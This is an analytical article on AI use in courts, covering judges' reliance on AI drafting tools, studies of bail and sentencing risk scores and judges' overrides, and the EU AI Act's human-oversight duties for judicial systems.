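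The second view is persuasive. A judge who tries to explain a result and finds that the explanation fails learns that the result is probably wrong. A judge who has software write the explanation loses that warning, because the software can produce a fluent paragraph for either side. This matters less for an order extending a deadline, which needs little explanation, but the Quebec rule makes no obvious allowance for the difference.

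The rule on summaries is harder to defend. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer interviewed by Canadian Lawyer, calls the distinction between describing and judging unworkable and objects that it gives up one of AI's strengths, spotting inconsistencies. Software that reduces a 300-page file to two pages also leaves out most of the material, and each omission implies that the missing part did not matter. A judge who checks every sentence of the summary against the source may still not notice what was left out.

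The guidelines do not require judges to disclose that they used AI. Lee objects that a false citation is then the only reliable sign of AI use, and that lawyers must check for one.

Lee also discusses an older Canadian case, *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, in which a trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions into the reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. The challenger has to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not think about the issues and decide them independently. Lee expects that a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. In practice it might be more likely to pass, because the losing side usually has no chatbot output to compare with the judgment, as it would have a party's submissions, and so the presumption in the judge's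 favour stands.

### Whether help can be worse than handing over

The texts discussed so far all assume that AI is safer when it helps a judge than when it replaces one, but there is an argument for the opposite view.

One argument against using AI as a judge starts from the claim that people and AI reach legal conclusions in different ways. A judge, at least in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe, begins with a general rule and works out what it means for the case, whereas a language model works from patterns in earlier text. Paar (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Graz, considers AI structurally incompatible with judging and thinks attempts to make it good enough will fail.

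Judges make poor monitors of software because it is so unlike them. People tend to assume that software sees the world as they do, so they miss mistakes that no person would make. They also find errors especially hard to detect in tasks they do badly themselves, which are the tasks courts most want to give to software. Judges always have other work too, which makes it even harder to stay vigilant. Eventually the judge signs whatever the software produces, which means the court has delegated the decision without admitting it.

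Openly delegating decisions to software would at least require a law, and lawmakers would presumably want strong proof that the software was safe. A court that wants only an assistant can point to the judge as the safeguard, so the software faces weaker requirements but ends up doing the same job.

This last point is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on the claim about how AI reasons. A judge would be less vigilant with software that drafted excellent judgments than with software that drafted bad ones. The middle of the argument is weaker. Much of the evidence about fading attention and skill comes from flying, driving and medicine, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign so far that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. The comparison also assumes that lawmakers are careful. A parliament desperate to clear a backlog might approve a bad system, and no judge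 would then be there to reject even its most absurd results.

The argument comes with a scale of uses, which runs from work that hardly touches the decision to work that could replace it:

| Use | Example | What the software contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the decision | Answering the public's questions, removing names from published rulings | Nothing to the decision itself |
| Organising the case | Transcribing a hearing, retrieving documents | Existing material in a handier form |
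| Summarising | Condensing an expert's report | A choice of what matters |
| Detecting and predicting | Finding similar cases, making a prediction from the case file | Information the judge did not have |
| Answering questions about the case | Stating whether a manufacturer is liable on given facts | A legal conclusion |
| Drafting and recommending | Writing a full judgment, or several to choose from | A decision ready to sign |

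The proposed solution is to assign each task to either the judge or the software. Courts would hand the tasks in the first two rows entirely to the software after testing it, because those tasks never needed a judge's skills. In the other rows, the contributions of judge and software can become impossible to separate, so someone would have to choose which of them does each task, even if that meant banning AI from it.

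This would clearly appeal to anyone worried about role ambiguity, because every task would have one owner. But the boundary is hard to find. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) quotes an Australian judge, Michael Lee, who wants technology to do only work that "does not itself require human judgment". Lee had just ordered the parties in a class action involving McDonald's to look into using AI to make an enormous body of information intelligible. That surely involves deciding what is important, which puts the task in the third row at least.

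Some of the entangled tasks might be divided more finely between AI and the judge. Arthur Goldstuck, the head of a South African technology research firm, suggests in Mawson's article that AI could search the evidence for contradictions while the judge decides what they mean for a witness's credibility. That seems reasonable, although the judge would have to remember that the software may have missed an important contradiction.

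### Drafts by assistants

Judges worked from other people's drafts long before AI, and US federal judges still work from drafts by their clerks. If that is acceptable, it is not obvious why working from a machine's draft should be less acceptable.

In 1999 the South African lawyer Peter Reynolds arbitrated a commercial dispute. He told Milo, then a trainee, what he thought of the dispute and how to frame the award. Milo wrote the first draft, and Reynolds restructured it and made substantive changes. The losing company learned of Milo's work from Reynolds's itemised bill and asked the courts to set the award aside, arguing that Reynolds had delegated his decision.

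The Supreme Court of Appeal sided with Reynolds. The parties had agreed that his assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under his direction, but the assistant could not make the decision for him. The question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

The analogy helps only with drafts produced in the same way. Reynolds had formed his views before Milo started writing. The parties had consented to an assistant, whereas people in court usually cannot choose how their judge works. The bill revealed what had happened. A court could also question Milo about his instructions. The best record of a chatbot's instructions is the conversation, which the judge may not have kept.

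Parties can agree to give AI a larger role. Milo describes a service that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. AI summarises the submissions, the parties check the summaries, and the AI drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review and finalise. The arbitrator sees the draft before forming a view, but the parties have agreed to this. Without such agreement, a court may set an award aside. According to a report that Milo cites, the Quebec Superior Court did this in April 2026 to an award with invented citations, because the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision to AI.

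Judges disagree about how much drafting they could delegate. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held three hour-long focus groups with 12 UK judges for *Interacting with AI at Work*. Five sat on the Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in a county court.

Most of the Supreme Court judges said they wrote their own judgments. One described letting an assistant do research or prepare a chronology, then going back to the cases and documents before writing. Another would happily have let AI write about three-quarters of a judgment, covering the facts, the law and the arguments, and then added "this is my decision". A third participant wanted AI to read the paperwork and suggest the right answer, which would save 10% of the judge's time.

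The judges' views on using AI to set out the facts depended on their court. Appeal judges usually take the facts from the court below and found it tedious to set them out again. Trial judges have to work out who is telling the truth, and the county court judge was firm that this is a task for humans. A rule that let AI draft "the facts" would therefore give appeal judges clerical help but transfer the main part of a trial judge's work to AI.

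Several participants worried about skills. One pointed out that judges browsing the case papers sometimes come across a document that does not fit, which they would miss if they read only what AI had extracted. Others feared that the public would lose confidence if it suspected judges of rubber-stamping a machine's answers.

The twelve judges who volunteered, eleven of them from the High Court or above, cannot represent the judges who handle most cases. Solovey and colleagues also recorded what the judges thought about AI but not how they behaved when given a draft. Some of the judges noticed this gap and suggested a randomised trial comparing how often appeal courts overturned decisions made with and without AI.

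### Three judges and one drafting tool

Suppose three judges, Adams, Baker and Cole, hear contract disputes in the same court and use the same drafting software.

Adams reads the file, hears both sides and rules in favor of the tenant of a shop. She then gives the software the result and her reasons, and edits the draft it writes. Her position is much like Reynolds's, and it would be odd to say that the machine decided. She passes Opperman's test but does not meet Quebec's guidelines, because software drafted her reasons.

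Now suppose Adams gives the software only the result and lets it find the reasons. She is still the decision-maker, but the stated reasons are no longer hers, though they may be better. The losing landlord might appeal against an argument that played no part in the decision, and Adams may never discover that her own argument was bad. It is therefore more useful to ask whether she had reasons before the draft existed.

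Baker starts with the draft, which recommends a ruling for the landlord, and after reading the file he agrees. As with the judge who saw Loomis's score, the finished judgment cannot show whether he would have reached the same result unaided.

When lawyers tell a judge how to rule and why, the other side's lawyers argue against them, but nobody argues against a single draft. This weakens the reply Baker could make, that judges always read other people's proposals before deciding. His reply would be stronger if he had asked for one draft in favour of each side, or had noted a provisional view before reading any draft. If he only checked that the draft was plausible, he used his power to decide but made little of the decision himself.

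Cole has signed 200 drafts in a row without changing a word, but this alone does not prove rubber-stamping. If the drafts are independent, a judge who reviewed them all properly would sign n in a row unchanged with probability pⁿ, where p is the share of drafts that need no change. If one draft in 20 needs a change, the chance of 200 unchanged drafts in a row is about 1 in 28,500, and Cole is almost certainly not reviewing them. If one in 100 needs a change, the chance is about 1 in 7. If only one in 1,000 does, it is about 4 in 5, and we can infer almost nothing from the record about whether Cole reviews the drafts.

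The court would need to know how good the drafts are before it could assess Cole. For routine orders, they might be nearly perfect. For contested disputes, it would be hard to believe that 200 drafts needed no change of wording, given how much care the UK judges said they put into their language. An appeal court would be unlikely to notice that Cole had left the drafts unchanged, because it sees one judgment at a time and has no draft to compare it with. The court administration could notice if it kept the drafts.

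## The judge as corrector of the system's errors

A judge in the corrective role is meant to change the system's wrong outputs and leave the rest alone. A judge who overrides a third of the risk scores may make worse decisions than one who accepts them all. Nearly all the evidence on whether judges succeed in this role concerns risk scores, because researchers can check whether a defendant returned to court but can't check the right answer to a contract dispute in the same way.

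### What a corrector needs

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the judge works from the same recorded facts as the tool (X), but is also influenced by unrecorded facts (U) and noise (ε). When judge and tool disagree, the judge may know something that isn't in the data, or may have noticed that an entry in X is false. But the judge may also have reacted to something irrelevant, such as the defendant's manner, or may weigh the same facts differently. Overrides have a fair chance of improving the result when they draw on an unrecorded fact or correct a false entry, but those that come from noise or different weights usually don't improve it, because statistical tools are good at weighing a few recorded facts consistently.

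Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions in New York City, which suggests how much harm noise in judges' decisions can do. Judges there released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A statistical model that only imitated the judges did better at reducing crime than they did. The model had no access to unrecorded facts, but it apparently gained more from removing the noise than it lost by missing those facts.

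Still, tools do lack information that judges have. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* analyzes 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, using a large set of simple decision rules built for each of 21 magistrates. The share of a magistrate's rulings that none of these rules could predict ranged from 2% to 33%. In a sample checked against case records, every such ruling stemmed from an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the database did not contain. Judges need this kind of information to correct a tool's errors, although the study had no data on whether the rulings turned out well.

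Information is of little use to a judge who has no time to look at it. In an experiment on bail decisions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. A judge who decides a case on two facts, both probably already in the tool's data, has no additional information with which to correct the tool.

Judges also need feedback to correct a system's errors. Members of the public predicted reoffending relatively well in a study where they learned after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse in studies where they did not. Judges mostly do not learn whether they were right, and they never do for defendants they detain.

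### Counting the overrides

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, to detain or to release, and 800 of them are right. The judge overrides 150. If k of those 150 recommendations were wrong, the judge has corrected k mistakes and made 150 − k new ones. The number of right decisions is then

800 + k − (150 − k) = 650 + 2k,

which is greater than 800 only if k is greater than 75. Accuracy rises only if more than half of the recommendations that the judge overrode were wrong.

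That standard is harder to meet than it may sound, because only a fifth of the tool's recommendations are wrong. A judge who overrode the tool in 150 cases chosen at random would pick out about 30 wrong recommendations, and the number of right decisions would fall to 710. To break even, the judge has to find wrong recommendations at two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

The calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a court may weigh them differently. Suppose all 150 overrides release someone whom the tool would have detained, and the court thinks that jailing a harmless person is twice as bad as releasing someone who then misses court or offends. Each correct override gains two points and each mistaken one loses one, so a judge with k correct overrides improves on the tool if 2k is greater than 150 − k, or k is greater than 50. If the court thinks that jailing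 a harmless person is only half as bad as the other mistake, the judge needs more than 100 correct overrides. Two courts could therefore disagree about whether the judge was a good corrector, even if they reviewed the same overrides and made no arithmetic errors.

### The conduct that nobody observes

To find k, a court would have to know how each defendant would have behaved on release, but it learns this only for the defendants it releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

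Suppose that in 100 of the 150 overrides the judge released someone whom the tool would have detained, and in the other 50 the judge detained someone whom the tool would have released. Of the 100 people released, 60 come to court and stay out of trouble and 40 do not, so the judge has corrected 60 mistakes and made 40. If none of the 50 people in jail would have missed court or got into trouble, k is 60 and the overrides have reduced the number of right decisions by 30. If all of them would have, k is 110 and the overrides have increased it by 70. The court's records fit both cases equally well. A real court would not know that the tool was right 800 times either, since that figure also depends on what people kept in jail would have done.

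Jailed defendants may differ from released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for something in U, such as a threat that the victim described at the hearing. The behavior of the released defendants is therefore not a reliable guide to how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

The missing outcomes also distort what judges learn from experience. A released defendant who commits a robbery comes back to court and may appear in the newspapers, but a detained defendant who would have been harmless has no chance to show it. A conscientious judge who adjusts to the visible mistakes could detain more and more people without ever seeing evidence against doing so.

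### The Dane County trial

Researchers can get around the missing outcomes if chance decides which cases the judge sees with the tool's output. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported the first results of such a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even.

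In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no money down, and cash bail.

The published analysis covers 1,891 cases. The judge gave a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout and 705 of the 948 cases with it. Defendants missed a court date in 29.3% of cases without the printout and 29.7% of those with it. The rates of new criminal activity were 28.0% and 27.3%. Imai and colleagues found hints of an effect on women and on high-risk men, but little effect overall.

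The totals conceal some movement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with what the tool recommended, including in the cases where the judge never saw the recommendation:

| Recommendation and decision | Judge had no printout | Judge had the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended, judge agreed | 510 | 543 |
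| Cash bail recommended, judge agreed | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge gave a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond recommended, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

The judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without the printout and in about 76% with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen, but this seems to be a slip, since 70% is the rate without the printout. Either way, the judge would have made most of those decisions without the printout, so most of the agreement was not reliance on the tool.

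The judge moved towards the tool's recommendations in both directions. Among defendants for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the share given it rose from 43% to 52%. Among those for whom it recommended a signature bond, the share given cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. These changes cancelled out in the total, so the printout seems to have changed who had to pay bail but not how many people did.

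All these figures are limited by how few judges they describe. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the analysis covers only one judge. That judge handled cases both with and without the printout, and could have learned from the printouts which factors the tool counts and applied them in every case, which would hide an effect. Imai and colleagues checked whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no sign of it.

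### Judge, judge with tool, tool alone

The 2024 paper examines whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. A decision counts as correct if the judge gives a signature bond to a defendant who would behave on one, or requires cash bail from a defendant who would not. Accuracy is again hard to measure because nobody sees how the defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it.

The solution rests on a short piece of algebra. Let s be the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows s, but because chance decided who got the printout, it should be about the same in both groups. Everyone in that share either gets a signature bond and is seen to behave, or gets cash bail unnecessarily. Unnecessary cash bail is therefore s − T, where T is the share of all cases in which a defendant got a signature bond and behaved. The change that the printout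 causes is

(s − T₁) − (s − T₀) = T₀ − T₁,

where 1 marks the group with the printout and 0 the group without. The unknown s drops out. Researchers still cannot tell how often the judge was wrong, but they can tell whether the printout made the judge wrong more often or less.

In the counts that Imai and colleagues first published, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) got a signature bond and had no new criminal activity without the printout, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it. Unnecessary cash bail thus fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by new criminal activity fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%. The combined improvement is less than two points, which chance could easily produce in a sample of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and a more refined method, also found no significant change. A trial this small could have missed a real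 gain of two or three points, so these results do not show that the printout had no effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues also describe their results as an illustration of the method on interim data, not the trial's final results.

They also estimated how the tool would have performed alone. No defendant's bail depended on the tool alone, so they could calculate only a range for its performance. Even so, the tool alone would clearly have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, especially on defendants who were not white. It would not have been detectably better at identifying defendants who went on to offend. They also tested Llama 3, an open language model that newer ones have long since overtaken, on the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judge.

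For missed court dates and for violent offences, the tool alone would have made significantly more mistakes in total than the judge with the printout. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations only in the 150 overrides, so more than half of those overrides were correct on those measures. But a lenient judge makes fewer mistakes than a tool that is too harsh, even without any skill at finding the tool's errors. About 70% of the overrides were lenient, and only about one defendant in 20 went on to a violent offence. Nearly everyone for whom the tool recommended cash bail would have been harmless by that measure, so a judge could have chosen some of them at random, given them signature bonds and been right almost every time.

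Ben-Michael and colleagues separately examined the cases in which the tool recommended cash bail. In those cases, seeing the recommendation did not make the judge detectably better at choosing which defendants to exempt from cash bail.

Whether a court should prefer the judge to the tool also depends on how it weighs unnecessary cash bail against a signature bond that ends in a new offence. On new criminal activity, the judge alone comes out ahead if the court considers the first mistake at least 1.78 times as bad as the second. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. The tool did not come out ahead at any ratio tested, from one hundredth to one hundred.

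They also found that the judge would benefit from seeing the recommendation only in extreme cases, where both six-point scores were fairly high and the tool had also flagged the case for violence. Even showing it only in those cases would have reduced mistaken decisions by only about one in a hundred.

### Which overrides help

Before there were any field trials, researchers had doubts about how well people correct an algorithm's errors. In a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who received an algorithm's risk predictions made better predictions than people who did not, but significantly worse ones than the algorithm. They would have done better to copy it. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the participants were not judges and had no defendant in front of them. They therefore had little information that the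 algorithm lacked, which made it hard to beat.

Real judges have more information, but most seem to use it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of defendants released by lenient judges therefore gives some idea of how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. Most chose no better than at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

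The sample had 62 judges, so about six were good correctors, which is a small group to draw lessons from. To find out what set these judges apart, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm did not have, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and out-of-state addresses. Adding these facts to a statistical model improved its predictions of the good correctors' decisions, which suggests that they were using such information. It made the model's predictions for the other judges worse.

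The good correctors were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or offend. The algorithm lacks this information, so it belongs to U, but judges still made mistakes by relying on it. A corrector who knows more than the tool therefore also has to know which of the extra facts matter, and it is hard to see how anyone would learn that without feedback.

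These results are compatible with those from Dane County. The judge there might be one of the judges who correct errors well, or might only have looked like one because the PSA was so harsh.

Sentencing is harder to study because judges consider more than risk. In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk assessment for felony sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to it. An earlier version of the paper reports that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. But judges also systematically departed from the recommendations, and Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

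According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a simulation in the Virginia study suggests that if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert people from prison, they would have imposed shorter sentences and imprisoned fewer people, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. That is roughly what the legislature wanted, so by its standard the overrides did harm. However, the simulation assumes that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score. If the judges imprisoned people for good reasons that the score did not reflect, following the tool would have led to more reoffending than the simulation shows.

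The 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concludes that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The most favourable evidence it cites is a 2019 analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool. If half of all defendants would otherwise go to jail, that would lower the share to about 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the one randomised trial found almost no effect. The review is not systematic, but its conclusion about effects seems right. That conclusion is less informative about how well judges correct a tool's errors, because a tool can have no net effect if judges ignore it or if they follow it and override it equally badly.

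### Wrong scores on the screen

None of these studies examines what people do when the tool has made a plain mistake, like the false conviction in the bail example. The best evidence on this comes from outside the courts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave most reports a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and a worker who did not want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

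The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for values that were not zero, so some of the scores on the screen were wrong. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers had done, in a dataset of 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers used their own judgment as well as the screen. They investigated 66% of all the reports with a mandatory flag, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were much better at spotting errors when the fault had made a score too low. Among reports that showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often right, as the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families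 in that range.

Although this is the clearest example of people in the loop correcting a system, the recalculated score is only what the tool should have shown, and it may also have been wrong about the child. A mistaken flag still led to an investigation more than half the time, although some of those families may have needed one for other reasons. The workers were not noticeably good at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. In a bail court, missing those errors would be more worrying than missing scores that were too low, because a score that is too high can lead to someone being jailed.

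Judges may not share that weakness. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

The researchers suggest several reasons why the call workers did so well. They had heard the call, and they had the access and time to check the county's records themselves. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read the records without a score. Workers who start later may never learn to do this.

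The screen showed only the score, not the facts behind it. The researchers point out that if it had shown them, workers might have noticed the zeros and found the fault. Or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The bail judge in the running example is in that second situation, because the report lists "prior violent conviction: yes" and the judge has neither the old file nor the time to read it. Unlike the judge, the call workers had another source to compare the score with. As far as anyone knows, they were no more suspicious by nature.

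### A tool that judges ignored

In Pennsylvania's criminal courts, some people ignored a sentencing risk assessment altogether. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 people in those courts and related agencies, 15 of them judges, about the tool, which took effect in July 2020. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could recall a case in which it had changed what they did. The state sentencing commission's own figures also showed no effect.

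After a decade of argument and more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions, the commission removed the parts of the tool that critics disliked most, including the display of the score. The final version still calculates a risk score from 0 to 18, but it shows the judge only "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a background report on the defendant. It does not indicate whether the risk is low or high, so the judge has no prediction to correct.

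The judges had various reasons for ignoring the tool. Most already had firm habits about when to order a report, and nearly half thought the reports told them little that they could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report could take 60 days or more, and some defendants would spend that time in jail. About half worried that the tool left out the defendant's humanity, and one judge said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Many did not know what the tool did or where to find it on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

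Pruss approached 86 judges and spoke to 15. She suspects that those who agreed knew more about risk assessment than most judges. If so, judges in general may use the tool even less than the ones she interviewed.

This can be seen as independent judgment. The judges mostly accepted sentencing guidelines, and several wanted more data, for example on how different sentences affect reoffending. They considered a tool that gave them no useful information and continued to decide cases themselves, which should reassure anyone who fears that judges will defer to software.

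But it also means that nobody was checking the tool. A judge who does not know that it exists has not formed an independent view of it. If it labelled the wrong people for years, none of these judges would notice. Those errors do little harm while everyone ignores the tool. Several of the judges thought, however, that a tool like this might help younger and less experienced colleagues, and a new judge who relied on it would be using something the older judges had never tested. Courts also cannot assume that judges will ignore a tool's recommendations. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations in Kentucky raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

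Both readings can be true of the same judge, because they concern different roles. A judge who ignores the tool may be an admirable decision-maker but does not correct the tool, so good decisions alone don't prove that a judge is correcting it. Better evidence would be more overrides where the recommendation was wrong than where it was right. The call workers in Allegheny County showed that pattern, as did about one bail judge in ten in the study by Angelova and colleagues. In Pennsylvania's courts, there were hardly any decisions in which to look for it.

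### When a prediction error is the right decision

So far a wrong decision has meant one that the defendant's later conduct proved wrong. The law often asks judges for something else.

American bail laws differ in what they tell judges to consider. According to Imai and colleagues, some states direct judges to weigh both the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk of a new crime, while New York allows them to consider only the risk of missing court. Suppose a tool in New York gives a man a low score for missing court and a high one for a new arrest, and recommends detention. The judge releases him. He comes to every hearing, but police arrest him for shoplifting before the case ends. A researcher who measures success by new arrests will record the release as the judge's mistake. Under the law as Imai and colleagues describe it, the judge was right to release him, and the recommendation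 rested on a risk that the judge was not allowed to consider.

Even where the tool and the law concern the same risk, a correct decision can have a bad outcome. If the law allows detention only when someone will probably flee, a judge should release a man with a 30% chance of fleeing. Three in ten such men will flee, and each will count as a prediction error. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, since many crimes go undetected.

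The gap is wider in sentencing, where judges also consider what the offender deserves and whether a sentence will deter others. A researcher who reads every sentence as a prediction leaves out the judge's other aims, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. Stevenson and Doleac likewise see signs of "alternative objectives" in the Virginia overrides. The tool gave young people higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, and strict adherence would have lengthened their sentences, but judges were often more lenient with them. This leniency was poor prediction, but it may well have been right as sentencing, because many people think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime.

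But judges could use the same argument to excuse almost any override. Virginia's judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score, and no legitimate aim of sentencing explains the difference. An outsider who sees only the scores and the sentences cannot tell whether a departure reflects mercy, prejudice or a fact the tool missed.

The judge's reason for the override, if the court recorded it at the time, would help to separate corrections from other overrides. "The robbery conviction on this form is false" is a correction, and a clerk with the old file can confirm it in a few minutes. The tool already counted the defendant's age, so "He is 19" is not a correction but a claim about how the law should treat his youth. An appeal court has to decide whether that claim is wrong, because data on reoffending cannot show it.

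## The judge as legally required overseer

The EU AI Act requires courts that use certain AI systems to assign people to oversee those systems. A judge who rules on bail with a system's help thinks about one defendant and is finished after giving the ruling, but an overseer has to know how the software behaves across many cases, notice when it goes wrong and step in.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* defines a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor a system and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A judge who approves every score without thinking does not meet this definition, even if no score takes effect until the judge approves it.

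The Act's one aim for oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Of the nine roles, this mainly covers correcting outputs and taking over when the system fails. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) discuss two further hopes for oversight, that it will provide someone to hold accountable and bring empathy into decisions, and conclude that the Act supports these only in part. The gap probably matters less in a court than in a bank, because procedural law already entitles a defendant to a hearing and usually to reasons.

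### Which court software the Act covers

The oversight duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 8 covers AI systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts (text reproduced by the legal website Springlex). Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, excludes purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect individual cases, such as removing names from judgments and communication between staff (text reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX).

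Software that suggests case law for a pending dispute or drafts a ruling therefore falls under point 8. Cuatrecasas (2026), a law firm, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude the same software when lawyers use it, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The Commission opened the draft for consultation in May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

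The word "intended" leaves a gap because a general chatbot is not obviously intended for judges. A judge who pastes a case file into one may be using a system that nobody designed for a judge to oversee. Under Article 25, anyone who gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, but it would be strange to treat a judge who uses a chatbot as its manufacturer.

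Whether these duties apply to risk scores is uncertain for another reason. A bail score seems to fit point 8 because it helps a judge apply the law to a defendant's circumstances, but the tool must also be an AI system as the Act defines one. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the legal definition need not match the technical one. A points table like the one in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) might fall outside the legal definition, and then none of the duties described here would apply to the best-studied type of decision-support system.

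Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet one of four conditions:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Possible example in a court |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting new filings by type |
| It improves the result of work a human has already completed | Polishing the language of a finished judgment |
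| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a human properly reviews it | Pointing out, after the ruling, that a sentence is unusually long for that judge |
| It performs a preparatory task | Indexing the documents in a case file |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating a person using their personal data, so a tool that scores defendants cannot use the exemption.

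Tools that summarize case files are hard to classify. A provider could argue that condensing a file only prepares the judge's work, but a summary that leaves out the one document supporting an alibi has materially influenced the outcome. The provider makes the first assessment and must document it, so a company with an interest in avoiding the rules is the first to decide whether the court needs an overseer.

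### What the vendor and the court must each do

Article 14 is mainly about design. In the consolidated text of July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page displays, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
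- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

A vendor could satisfy this article by supplying a clear manual and a working stop button, even if no one in the court ever uses them. The duty to put someone in charge falls on the deployer under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the overseers must be individuals with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system using the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance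 authority, which regulates such products.

Article 26 lets the deployer decide how to organise oversight, including how many overseers to appoint and how much time to give them. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for lacking rules on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate in fields such as policing. The Act does not require a second confirmation of a defendant's score before a judge uses it to jail them.

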